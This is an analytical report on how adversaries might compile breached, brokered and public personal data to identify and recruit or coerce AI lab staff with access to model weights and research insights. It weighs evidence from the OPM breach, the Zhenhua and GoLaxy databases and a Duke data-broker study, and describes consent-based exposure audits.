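# Threats to AI lab staff from adversaries who compile personal and financial data on insiders

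## What the threat is and who the adversaries are

An AI developer's most valuable assets are its trained models and its knowledge of how to build better ones. Foreign intelligence services, criminal groups and rival companies all have reasons to want this information, and one way to get it is through the people who already work with it. Like everyone, these people leave records, such as a password exposed in a breach, an old address offered for sale, or a conference talk that names a project. An adversary who combines these records may learn which employee has access to the information and what might lead that employee to help. Protecting employees against this involves computer security, hiring practices, privacy and staff welfare.

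### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists of model weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the numbers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word on average), so the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is why a copy is worth stealing.

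The developer also has no control over a thief who runs the weights on their own machines, whereas it can refuse a customer's request, log it or close the account. The thief still needs hardware and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), though RAND notes that the weights may reveal the architecture.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, lists examples such as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that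 rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year, so a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third of a rival's computing power for the same performance.

Stolen weights immediately give the thief one working model, which becomes outdated over time. A stolen insight applies to every model the thief trains afterwards, but using it requires chips, data and engineers. A thief who lacks these can still sell the insight.

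The two kinds of secret also differ in size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most important are short. Participants in RAND's 2026 study said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or casual talk at a party.

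### Why go through a person

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors. The insiders who matter most here are staff who can reach model weights, algorithmic insights or the systems that protect them. An outside intruder has to get past every layer of defence, while these staff are already past most of them. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study specialised in insider threats, but the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

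How much easier it is to go through an employee depends on whether the adversary wants research insights or model weights. An employee may only have to talk to share an insight, but taking weights requires doing something on a system that the developer can monitor, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. RAND argues that developers can put weights behind interfaces that resist copying. At a company that has done this, even a willing engineer acting alone may be unable to deliver the model, but could still explain how the company trained it.

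Recruitment also carries a risk that a software exploit does not. The employee may tell someone.

### From scattered records to an approach

The threat can be described in five steps: an adversary gathers records, links them, infers who has access, finds a motive or pressure point, and approaches the insider. This sequence is a simplification and is not based on any known operation against an AI developer. Real adversaries skip steps or take them out of order.

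To gather data on insiders, adversaries need records about people who might work at the developer. These records come from breaches, data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data about people who are not their customers), and what staff and their families have posted. The employer controls little of this data, and nobody can get back every copy of a file stolen years ago. Defenders can reduce the data that is still for sale or public, and can find out what has already leaked so that staff know what a stranger might know about them.

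Separate records are of limited use until the adversary works out which ones belong to the same person. This matching is called linkage, and it produces a compiled profile, a record of one person assembled from several sources. Linkage needs details that appear in more than one record, such as a phone number or an email address. Staff who use different contact details for different parts of their lives make linkage harder and more error-prone, and an adversary who makes a wrong match may waste the rest of the effort on the wrong person.

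The adversary then has to identify the few people who can reach weights or secret research. Job titles, papers, talks and public descriptions of projects help. The employer has more control here than at any earlier step, because it decides what it publishes about roles and how many people have access. If no employee can copy the weights alone, correctly guessing who works near them helps the adversary much less.

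To find a motive or pressure point, an adversary needs more intimate information, such as debts, a grievance, a secret, or a relative within reach of a hostile government. The adversary also has to guess at the person's character, because records show someone's circumstances but reveal little about how they will respond to them. Two people with the same debt may respond differently to a bribe. An employer can make this step harder by relieving the pressure, for example with financial help, or by making it safe to disclose a problem, since a secret the employer already knows is of little use for blackmail.

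The last stage is the approach, when the adversary contacts the insider. The contact may be friendly, paid or threatening, and the adversary needs a channel and a believable reason for getting in touch. The earlier stages can all happen without the employee or the employer noticing, so the approach is usually their first chance to detect the operation. The defence at this point depends on the employee recognising what is happening and reporting it.

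An adversary can make many approaches and needs only one to work. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative success rate of 1% and one approach to each of a hundred employees, that chance is 63%. RAND likewise cautions that its own estimates describe a single operation and understate the danger from repeated attempts. But independence is a doubtful assumption, because when one employee reports a suspicious contact, the security team can warn the others and make later approaches less likely to succeed.

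### Willing, deceived, coerced and planted insiders

A willing insider hands over secrets for money, out of resentment or from conviction. The RAND studies list this route as "bribes and cooperation". Compiled data help an adversary choose whom to approach by showing signs of debt or a career that has gone badly. The data play no part when the insider approaches the adversary first, so removing them will not prevent those cases.

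The deceived insider does not know that there is an adversary. A consultant might offer a fee for an hour's conversation about training methods, or a friendly researcher at a conference might ask unusually good questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this elicitation and added it to RAND's list of attacks on model weights, because insights can leak in conversation. To make the pretext plausible, the adversary mostly needs public, professional information, such as the target's field, colleagues and interests, and has far less use for financial records.

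Compiled data probably matter most for coercion, because an adversary has to tailor a threat to its target and must first know about the secret, debt or relative involved. Stolen medical, financial or family records could do the most harm in these cases, and coerced employees also have the strongest reason to want a way out.

A planted insider already works for the adversary when the developer hires them. The adversary has to make the applicant's own profile look ordinary, and personal data about real people may help give a false applicant a believable history. Removing existing staff from data brokers' databases does little to prevent this. The main defence is vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history, finances and ties before granting them access.

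People move between these categories. An employee tricked into a small indiscretion may later face a threat to expose it. Former employees do not fit neatly into any category. They have lost their logins, so they are no longer insiders by the definition above, but they still have their inside knowledge.

### RAND's classes of adversary

States, criminals and competitors have different budgets, so a defence that stops one may not slow another. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each to a security level, SL1 to SL5. The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so one government can run cheap and expensive operations that fall into different classes.

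| Class | Rough scale of the operation | Plain example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker attacking targets at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled senior researcher | SL3 |
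| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | One of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Where insiders fall in this table gives a rough idea of how valuable access is. RAND puts an employee acting alone in the same class, OC3, as ten professionals with a million dollars, because robust defence against either costs about the same. OC3 also includes industrial espionage organisations, which a competitor might hire.

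A security level is a set of protective measures that experts judge sufficient against the matching class of adversary and the classes below it. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, but at SL5, the highest level, it says only that one could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority state operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and insights, and a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

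In a 2026 study, twenty experts in security engineering and in AI research, safety, hardware and software security assessed a catalogue of attacks around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated human-intelligence threats (attacks that work through people) as highly feasible for every adversary class from OC1 to OC5, and treated them as the highest priority in discussion.

That result measures what twenty people thought feasible, not how often such attacks happen or succeed. It also covers very different acts. The study's examples of attacks open to even the weakest attackers include social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and risks from former employees, but not extortion or the placing of candidates. RAND's earlier interviewees had agreed less, giving widely varying estimates for human-intelligence attacks in 2024. The safest reading is that a developer cannot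 assume only governments attack through its staff. The result does not show that an amateur with $1,000 can compile a profile of a researcher and blackmail them with it.

### The public record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. But in 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best at the time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

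One incident since then comes close to a confirmed theft. In early October 2026, intruders used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies, to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks at first said it had no evidence that they had reached customers' models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. On 9 November it corrected this, saying the breach had affected "secrets [digital keys], datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A second intrusion occurred on 24 October through an outside cloud provider.

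Accounts differ slightly on what the intruders accessed. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, states that they accessed incomplete model weights. The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights among the compromised data and connects them with the second intrusion, but does not describe them as incomplete. These accounts do not establish that anyone has copied a finished model and run it. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and there is no sign that a leading developer's secret model was among them.

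The incident also doesn't look like the threat described above. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks said the attacks were part of a wider wave in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Uber, which lost drivers' data through the breach, told those drivers that the attacker had used an employee's login at its supplier, but there is no sign in the press accounts that anyone recruited or threatened that employee.

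The public record contains leaks and one breach whose details are unclear, but no known case in which an adversary used a compiled profile to obtain a leading model's weights. Many of the national-security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence that thefts have occurred. It is even weaker evidence for algorithmic insights, because people can pass these on in conversation, which leaves no entry in a server log.

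## Weighing the evidence that stolen records lead adversaries to insiders

Warnings about compiled profiles usually rest on three claims: that adversaries collect personal data in bulk, that they link the records to find out who has access to secrets, and that they use the result to recruit or coerce someone. Proof of a huge data theft proves only the first, because a government can steal millions of files and never use them, and it can identify a spy without trying to recruit him.

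Evidence for a claim counts as strong here if it consists of documents, company disclosures or detailed statements by named officials, moderate if credible people assert the claim but keep the proof secret, and weak if it consists of suspicion or a few anecdotes. The evidence is strong for collection, moderate for linkage, and weak for recruitment and coercion. Almost all of it concerns US government employees, especially intelligence officers, whose situation differs from that of AI researchers.

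### The theft of US clearance files

Applicants for a US security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their debts, relatives, foreign contacts and health. Investigators check the answers and add what they find to the file. A decade ago, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held most of these files, and intruders copied those of 21.5 million people, including officials, job applicants and spouses.

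The vetting files often recorded whether an applicant had sought help for a mental health condition, used illegal drugs or got into financial trouble through gambling, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Some also covered sexual history and whether a foreign government could put pressure on relatives abroad, according to Zach Dorfman's 2020 Foreign Policy investigation, *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. Investigators ask such questions to learn what an adversary could use against the applicant, so the files are an attractive target because the answers are close to the profile an adversary would otherwise have to compile.

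OPM noticed the first sign of the theft on 15 April 2015, about nine months after it began. In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team had warned OPM that someone was taking data from its network. OPM watched this intruder for two months to learn more, then expelled them on 27 May and believed the breach was over. But on 7 May another intruder had logged in with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. The second intruder took the background-check files in July and August, 4.2 million personnel records in December and, starting in March 2015, fingerprints.

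US officials were slow to publicly blame anyone for the OPM breach. As of August 2015, the government had officially blamed neither Beijing nor Moscow, according to The Washington Times (2015). A year later, the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) blamed only a "foreign adversary". Most outside experts suspected hackers working for the Chinese government. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr attributed the theft to China while announcing charges against four members of the Chinese military over a separate breach at the credit bureau Equifax. China often denies American accusations of hacking, according to Fortune (2020).

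### What the other thefts add

Barr also attributed thefts from the health insurer Anthem and the hotel group Marriott to China. Both companies disclosed the theft of more limited data than people often suggest when they group these breaches with OPM and Equifax as parts of one large database.

| Source of the data | Scale | What the intruders took | What it adds to the other files |
|---|---|---|---|
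| OPM, 2014–15 | 21.5 million people | Clearance files and 5.6 million people's fingerprints | Who has held or sought a clearance, and what might worry them |
| Anthem, 2014–15 | Nearly 79 million people | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses, some employment and income data | Where people live and work |
| Equifax, 2017 | About 147 million people | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses, some driving licence and card numbers | Identifiers for more than half of American adults |
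| Marriott, 2014–18 | Up to 383 million guest records | Names, contact details, dates of stays, some passport numbers | Where people travelled and when |

Three of these datasets contain Social Security numbers, so an adversary who holds them can match records almost without error. The hotel records don't contain these numbers, so the adversary has to match them by name, birth date and contact details, which produces more mistakes.

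Anthem said it had found no sign that the intruders reached medical claims or test results, and Equifax said the same of its main credit-report databases. Most of the intimate material in the four thefts therefore comes from OPM, and it covers only people who had some connection with a government clearance. For everyone else, the stolen data helps an adversary link records but reveals little about people's motives. To learn about the debts or health of an AI researcher with no government past, an adversary would have to look elsewhere, for example to data brokers. The Record's *Data brokers are selling US service members' secrets, researchers find* reports that brokers sold Duke University researchers such details about US service members for as little as 12 cents a person.

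The data is also getting old. A researcher who is 27 in 2026 was a teenager when hackers stole the OPM files, and would appear in them, if at all, as the child of someone else on record. Birth dates, relatives' names and Social Security numbers stay useful for decades, but an address or a debt from 2014 may mislead anyone who relies on it.

### Databases built from public material

Adversaries can also collect data without stealing it. In 2019 a source in China gave Christopher Balding, an American professor who had taught in Shenzhen, a copy of a database belonging to Zhenhua Data, a company in the same city. Zhenhua claimed to hold records on 2.4 million people. Internet 2.0, an Australian security firm, recovered records on about 250,000 of them, including 52,000 Americans, according to VOA's *China Data Leak Points to Massive Global Collection Effort*. Counts for other countries vary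 widely. For Australians, VOA gives 35,000, while a Washington Post opinion article, *The data dump that reveals the astonishing breadth of Beijing's interference operations* (2020), gives 2,770.

Balding and Potter describe the database in *Chinese Open Source Data Collection, Big Data, And Private Enterprise Work*. Zhenhua gathered material from Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and the news archive Factiva, and added family relationships, work histories and, for most people, a score whose formula Balding and Potter could not reconstruct. A few entries included analysts' notes. The people listed included politicians and their families, professors, scientists and technology executives. The entry on a former acting US Navy secretary named his wife and four children.

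Zhenhua denied having a database of two million people or any links to the Chinese government or military. It also said its product mainly connected people to their social media accounts, CPO Magazine reports.

Collecting public facts about prominent people is an ordinary business, and Balding and Potter themselves estimate that only 10–20% of the data was not publicly or easily available. They suspect, but are not certain, that some of that share came from hacking. They also found many organised-crime figures in the database and could not explain why. Banks buy lists of politicians, politicians' relatives and known criminals to screen their customers, so Zhenhua may have copied part of its database from such a list. If so, the relatives' names are weaker evidence of Chinese targeting than they seem.

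Public material can still be useful to an intelligence service. Zhenhua had already linked the data, and a career history that includes relatives' names saves an analyst work. But Balding and Potter saw no direct evidence that any Chinese agency had used the data against an individual. Their belief that Zhenhua sold to military and security clients rests mainly on the company's own claims and on background research into its staff and partners. The leak is good evidence that a company compiled profiles of foreigners and tried to sell them to the state, but it doesn't show that the product worked.

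A leak from I-Soon, a Shanghai security contractor, fills part of that gap. Fortune (2024) reports that experts who studied the company's internal documents in February 2024 pointed to messages about selling stolen data to the Ministry of Public Security and the Chinese military. PBS reports that the documents describe databases of hacked foreign data that I-Soon advertised and sold to Chinese police. So state customers paid for stolen records, whatever they then did with them.

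In August 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers disclosed documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that had built profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders (Defense One, *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*, 2025). A related database on Taiwan covers tens of thousands of people prominent in religion, academia and business, according to the Taipei Times (2026). GoLaxy claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions and used its profiles to manipulate people through AI-generated personas, according to Benson and Goldstein's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026). The company publicly denies any affiliation with a government agency (The Wire China, *GoLaxy in the News*, 2025).

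GoLaxy is the clearest case of a company that both compiled profiles and acted on them, but its business was propaganda, and it had not mounted a campaign in the United States, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). A firm that chooses people for their influence over public opinion will pick different people from an intelligence service seeking someone with access to a particular server.

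### Finding people who have secret access

Dorfman's investigation is the fullest public account of linkage. Three former US officials told him that around 2013 Chinese intelligence began identifying undercover CIA officers as they flew into countries in Africa and Europe. Sometimes surveillance started as soon as the officers cleared passport control. Officials believed that Chinese analysts had identified the officers by combining stolen travel, health and personnel records, whereas the CIA would once have suspected a traitor or a leak in its communications.

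Dorfman does not name the officials who drew this conclusion, and he writes that they lacked "a smoking gun". His named sources support other parts of the story, but none says on the record that stolen data exposed a particular officer. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, confirmed that China collected Americans' personal data in bulk. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described the damage assessment that followed the OPM theft. Gail Helt, a former CIA analyst, recalled how frightened her colleagues were.

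The four famous thefts, as investigators have dated them, also happened too late to explain how the trouble started. The CIA noticed the problem around 2013, but the OPM intruder took the background files in the summer of 2014, and the thefts from Anthem, Marriott and Equifax all began in 2014 or later. An earlier theft from OPM remains possible, since one of Dorfman's sources said that US intelligence learned of an initial hack there in 2012, and the House committee could not fully establish when the attackers first got in.

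Travel records fit the dates better. Two former CIA officials told Dorfman that by about 2010 China had databases for tracking flights and passenger lists, and other former officials said China had hacked biometric data from Bangkok's airport. China could also have learned about officers without bulk data. Between 2010 and 2012 it exploited a flaw in the CIA's covert communications system and imprisoned or killed dozens of the agency's sources, some of whom could have described the officers they had met.

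An example from Beijing shows more clearly how linkage could work. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers had no OPM file. China could compare the list of supposed State Department employees at the US embassy with the stolen files, and anyone missing from the files might be a spy. The Washington Post reported in September 2015, as Krebs on Security relates, that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy because of this. The withdrawal shows that the CIA thought the comparison would work, but not that China had made it. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it deleted only the people who guard its model weights from a public staff page, because anyone with an old copy of the page could see who they are.

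Evanina made the strongest on-the-record statement in August 2015, when the Los Angeles Times asked him whether foreign governments had used the stolen information against US operatives. He answered "Absolutely," according to Kelly's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*. Two unnamed officials said this use of the information had compromised at least one network of American engineers and scientists who helped undercover agents abroad. Evanina was in a position to know, but the question covered everything from tracking a person's flights to blackmail, and the details remained classified, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia, China 'aggressively' identifying U.S. operatives* (2015).

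Officials have made similar claims to different reporters five years apart, and the CIA changed its behaviour even though doing so had drawbacks. That seems enough to believe that linking datasets has exposed intelligence officers, but it doesn't show how often this has happened or which datasets were responsible.

### Recruitment and coercion

The evidence that adversaries use such data to recruit or coerce people is much thinner. One former counterintelligence executive told Dorfman that in 2012 Chinese and Russian operatives approached the spouses of several US officials whose work should have been hard to discover. In one case Chinese operatives tried to entrap an official's wife while she accompanied her children on a school trip to China. The source said foreign services usually take most of a visit to work out who is interesting, but this time they were ready at the airport.

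That detail suggests the operatives knew about the family in advance. But they might have learned about them from a visa application, a school's travel list or a talkative colleague, and the incident came two years before the known theft of the clearance files. US officials also wondered whether the OPM data had led to a rise in attempts to recruit Chinese American translators visiting relatives in China. Dorfman does not report that they found out, and he describes no case in which someone gave up secrets because of a stolen record.

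Other sources describe what an adversary could do. In the Los Angeles Times' *China and Russia are cross-indexing hacked data to target U.S. spies* (2015), the security analyst Peter Singer pointed out that a spy agency could compare the OPM files with data stolen from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, and look for someone to blackmail. This is plausible and rather simple, but Singer described it only as a possibility.

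The evidence that spies recruit people online is better. Chinese operations use online platforms to look for sources among government employees, soldiers and academics, according to FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that campaigns for a tougher policy on China. States also recruit staff at technology companies, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. But a recruiter can search a professional networking site for a job title without any stolen data, so cases like these don't show that compiled profiles guide recruitment.

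Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because a recruited employee usually doesn't know why the recruiter chose them. Even a full confession might reveal only how the first conversation went. Investigators would need the adversary's files, or a defector who had worked with those files, to prove that a compiled profile led to the approach.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

Dorfman's account is a poor guide to how an adversary would identify AI staff with access, and a somewhat better guide to what it might try to learn about them afterwards. Chinese intelligence had to discover that a supposed diplomat worked for the CIA, but an AI researcher's employer is usually named on papers, conference badges and professional profiles. An adversary mainly wants to know which of several thousand openly listed employees can reach something valuable. Insurance or hotel records are of very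 little use for that, though they could help it find a home address, notice regular travel or guess at a motive.

Intelligence agencies also know that foreign services are looking for their officers, and they train for it. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said people at some of the smaller AI companies he had advised hadn't thought about insider threats at all. An adversary might need less data to succeed against such a company than against the CIA. The larger developers have become more careful since then, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly all warned staff about spies who befriend or seduce employees.

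Two criminal cases involve insiders at AI developers, and neither shows that an adversary chose the employee from compiled data. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, one of which had offered him a job as chief technology officer. A company can find a suitable Google engineer through ordinary recruitment. If the charges are right, the job offer gave Ding a motive, and nobody needed to uncover a debt or a personal secret.

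More recently, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI, over a recording device in an executive conference room. The device was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. Prosecutors accuse him only of breaking a federal law on recording, not of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character". The charge doesn't establish that anyone else was involved, or how they might have found him.

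### Claims that spies are already inside

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, told a podcast that he was 90% sure China already had spies in both companies. He named nobody and said he did not want a witch-hunt. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026) reports him saying that the subject comes up among staff, sometimes as a joke. He also acknowledged that he was not an expert in security procedures. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reports that he offered no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

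Coxon spent about three years inside these companies, so his opinion counts for something. He would know how weak their defences are, for example how easily a colleague could copy a document or how little anyone checked a new employee's past. But he would know that spies had got past those defences only if he had seen one, or heard about one from somebody who had, and he does not claim this.

A manager at a large company could accept Coxon's estimate in full and still be more than 99.9% sure that any given colleague is not a spy. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees, each with the same independent chance of being a spy. The chance that there is at least one spy reaches 90% when each employee's chance is only about 1 in 2,200.

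By the same arithmetic, suspecting people by nationality would fail even if the fear were justified. World Journal cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China. At that share, 1,900 of the same 5,000 employees would come from China. The calculation implies between two and three spies on average. Even if all the spies were among those 1,900 people, someone who suspected the whole group would be wrong about more than 99.8% of them.

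A spy's presence at OpenAI would also not prove that anyone had used compiled data. China might have planted the person at OpenAI, or the employee might have volunteered to spy. Coxon's claim and the claim about stolen records could each be true without the other.

### What the lack of a known case is worth

The lack of a known case is reassuring only to the extent that such cases would become public. Suppose a security manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an adversary has used compiled data to pick out an employee of a leading AI developer. The lack of a known case should lower that estimate to about 47% if one in ten such operations would have become public by now, or to about 33% if half would have.

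Nobody has measured the rate of discovery, but the lower one seems more realistic to me than the higher one. Employees may not recognise an approach or may be too embarrassed to report it, companies preparing to sell shares have little wish to reveal a spy, and prosecutors charge what they can prove, which rarely includes how an adversary chose its target. Whatever the rate, the lack of a known case can only lower the estimate, because treating it as a sign of skilful spies would make the theory impossible to disprove.

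AI developers now warn their staff about approaches, the FBI's director calls protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and reporters are looking for such stories. If these efforts continue for several years without finding anyone whom an adversary chose from compiled records, that will be better evidence of safety than the lack of known cases so far.

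## Measuring what an outsider can learn about staff with access

In an exposure audit, an employer checks what a stranger could find or buy about an employee, with that person's consent. Nobody can yet say how often adversaries use compiled profiles, but a lab can use these audits to learn how much information about its staff is available, what it costs, and how much of it is true.

An audit's findings are themselves a profile of the employee, and probably a more accurate one than an adversary has, because the employee can correct the mistakes. If a developer stores a hundred of these profiles in one folder, an adversary who gets into it will find much of the data they would otherwise have to compile. It is safer to show the full findings only to the employee and give the employer a score. The auditor can also note that a broker sells health information about someone without recording the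 information itself.

Employees must be able to refuse an audit without penalty, and to know that neither their manager nor the people who handle vetting will see the details. Otherwise those with the most to hide, who stand to gain most from an audit, will be the first to decline. Partners and adult children appear in the same records, and the employee cannot consent for them, so the auditor has to ask them separately or leave them out.

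### Listing who has access

The audit starts with a list of staff with access. System permissions are a better source for this list than an organisation chart, because a storage administrator may be able to copy more than a famous research director can. The list also needs to include contractors and the support staff who can reset other people's passwords.

Model weights and algorithmic insights need separate lists of the staff who have access to them, and the lists may differ greatly in length. The Indian Express, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reports that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone who could open the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model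 weights.

If both accounts are right, only a few people at such a company could have access to the weights, while most of the engineers have access to the insights. An adversary who wants insights then hardly needs to work out who has access, because almost any engineer will do, so hiding individual job titles achieves little.

### How visible the access is from outside

For each person on the list, the auditor looks for information that reveals their access. Job titles on professional networking sites are the most obvious sign, especially titles that name a team. A paper's author list shows who worked on a method, and a note on contributions may show who did which part. Talks link a person's face to a project. Public code repositories keep a dated history of who changed what, sometimes along with a private email address.

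Much of this information helps the employee's career, and a developer that treats every trace as a fault will fail to persuade its own researchers. It is more useful to measure whether the traces together reveal which staff have access.

A developer can test how well outsiders can identify staff with access by asking an auditor who knows nothing about its internal permissions to name likely holders from public material. Suppose 40 of 5,000 employees can reach the weights, and the auditor names 50 people, of whom 20 are right. The precision, or share of named people who have access, is 20/50, or 40%. The recall, or share of people with access whom the auditor named, is 20/40, or 50%. Fifty names drawn at random would include 0.4 correct names on average, so in this example public material reveals a lot about who has access. The developer can repeat the test after changing its staff pages or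 job titles to see whether the change helped.

### What brokers sold to researchers from Duke University

Finances, health and family are harder to assess because much of this data is sold rather than publicly available. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) at Duke University searched the websites of 533 brokers for military terms, approached 12 American brokers as an unknown customer, and bought eight datasets from three of them.

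The researchers did not lie about who they were. They used a newly registered web address, gave only first names on the phone, said they were researchers doing market research, and mentioned Duke only if asked. After buying five datasets this way, they returned to the same three brokers using a web address ending in ".asia" and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore.

| Apparent location of buyer | Broker | People covered | Data sold besides names and home addresses | Price per person |
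|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 5,000 on active duty | Email, branch or agency | $0.20 |
| United States | 3 | 5,000 friends and relatives of military personnel | Email | $0.20 |
| United States | 3 | 15,000 military personnel | Email, checkboxes for 15 health conditions | just under $0.22 |
| United States | 4 | 5,000 on active duty | Email, mobile number | $0.125 |
| United States | 6 | 4,951 on active duty in Washington, Maryland and Virginia | Email, age, income, net worth, credit rating, politics, religion, marital status, home value | $0.213 |
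| Singapore | 3 | 5,000 serving or retired, same region | Email, mobile number | $0.32 |
| Singapore | 4 | 5,000 serving or retired | Email, mobile number, age, marital status, home value, interest in gambling | $0.12 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5,048 serving or retired, same region and selected bases | Email, net worth, credit rating, religion, ethnicity, ages and sexes of children | $0.25 |

The eight purchases totaled 49,999 records and cost just under $10,400, or about 21 cents per record. (Sherman and colleagues' total for the three purchases from "Singapore" is $100 lower than the sum of the prices they list.) Larger orders cost less per person. Broker 6 offered basic contact records for one cent each to anyone who bought at least 1.5 million.

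Broker 7, from which the team did not buy, quoted an extra half a cent per person for an interest in casinos and gambling, and one and a half cents for a credit rating. These details, which might hint at a motive, were much cheaper than the contact details they came with.

### What the sellers checked

Five of the 12 brokers, including all three that sold to the team, had no process for verifying the buyer beyond taking payment details. Broker 4 first wanted to confirm the buyer's identity by phone, then said the team could skip this by paying by wire transfer instead of credit card. Sherman and colleagues infer that some of these checks exist to make sure the broker gets paid.

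Other brokers were more careful. Broker 2 said it dealt only with verified companies, and Broker 5 doubted that the request came from a legitimate organisation. Brokers 10 and 11 wanted a nondisclosure agreement before describing their data in detail. But one broker's refusal did little to stop the purchase, because another sold similar data.

Broker 6 said its internal rules prevented it from selling health data on people in the armed services, public safety or government. Broker 9, which sells location data, said it excluded military bases, schools, government buildings, hospitals and abortion clinics. Neither restriction, as the brokers described them, covers the staff or offices of an AI developer.

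All three sellers also dealt with the ".asia" buyer, and treated it only slightly differently from the American one. A salesperson at Broker 4 complained of "having a hard time internally" because the firm could not vet a company with a ".asia" address. Broker 4 then withheld income and credit fields but sold everything else the team had asked for, including the gambling field. Broker 3 offered the ".asia" buyer only contact details, after selling health data to the American one. Sherman and colleagues could not tell whether this was a policy or the choice of a different salesperson. Broker 6 did not ask the apparently foreign buyer about its identity or plans.

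The experiment probably makes the sellers look somewhat more careless than they were. The team gave a Duke University address for its invoices, and its ".asia" website disclosed its connection to Duke. Sherman and colleagues saw no evidence that the brokers looked at the site, but a seller that read the invoice address had some reason to trust the buyer. Singapore is also a friendly country, and American rules on selling such data abroad have tightened since the study. The study shows that an unknown buyer could get the records in 2023, but it does not show how a broker would have treated a buyer with a suspicious name or address.

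The Duke study's prices are also weak evidence of how many AI researchers are in the brokers' files. Soldiers and veterans are a well-established marketing category, with ready-made mailing lists. Brokers do sort people by employer, since Broker 3's list of active-duty personnel named 339 branches and agencies. But the Duke researchers didn't try to buy a list of one technology company's staff. An audit of volunteers at an AI developer would show what share of them a broker covers.

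### Location data

Two brokers described their location data to the Duke team, which did not buy any. Both collected it through code built into phone apps and called it anonymous because each record carries a device number instead of a name. Broker 8 said its database covered the past three years, up to five days before the present. It also said it would be easy to work out where people live, since a phone has a home location. It offered to add habits and interests, inferred from people's movements, to a list of named people, so it could evidently match device numbers to names.

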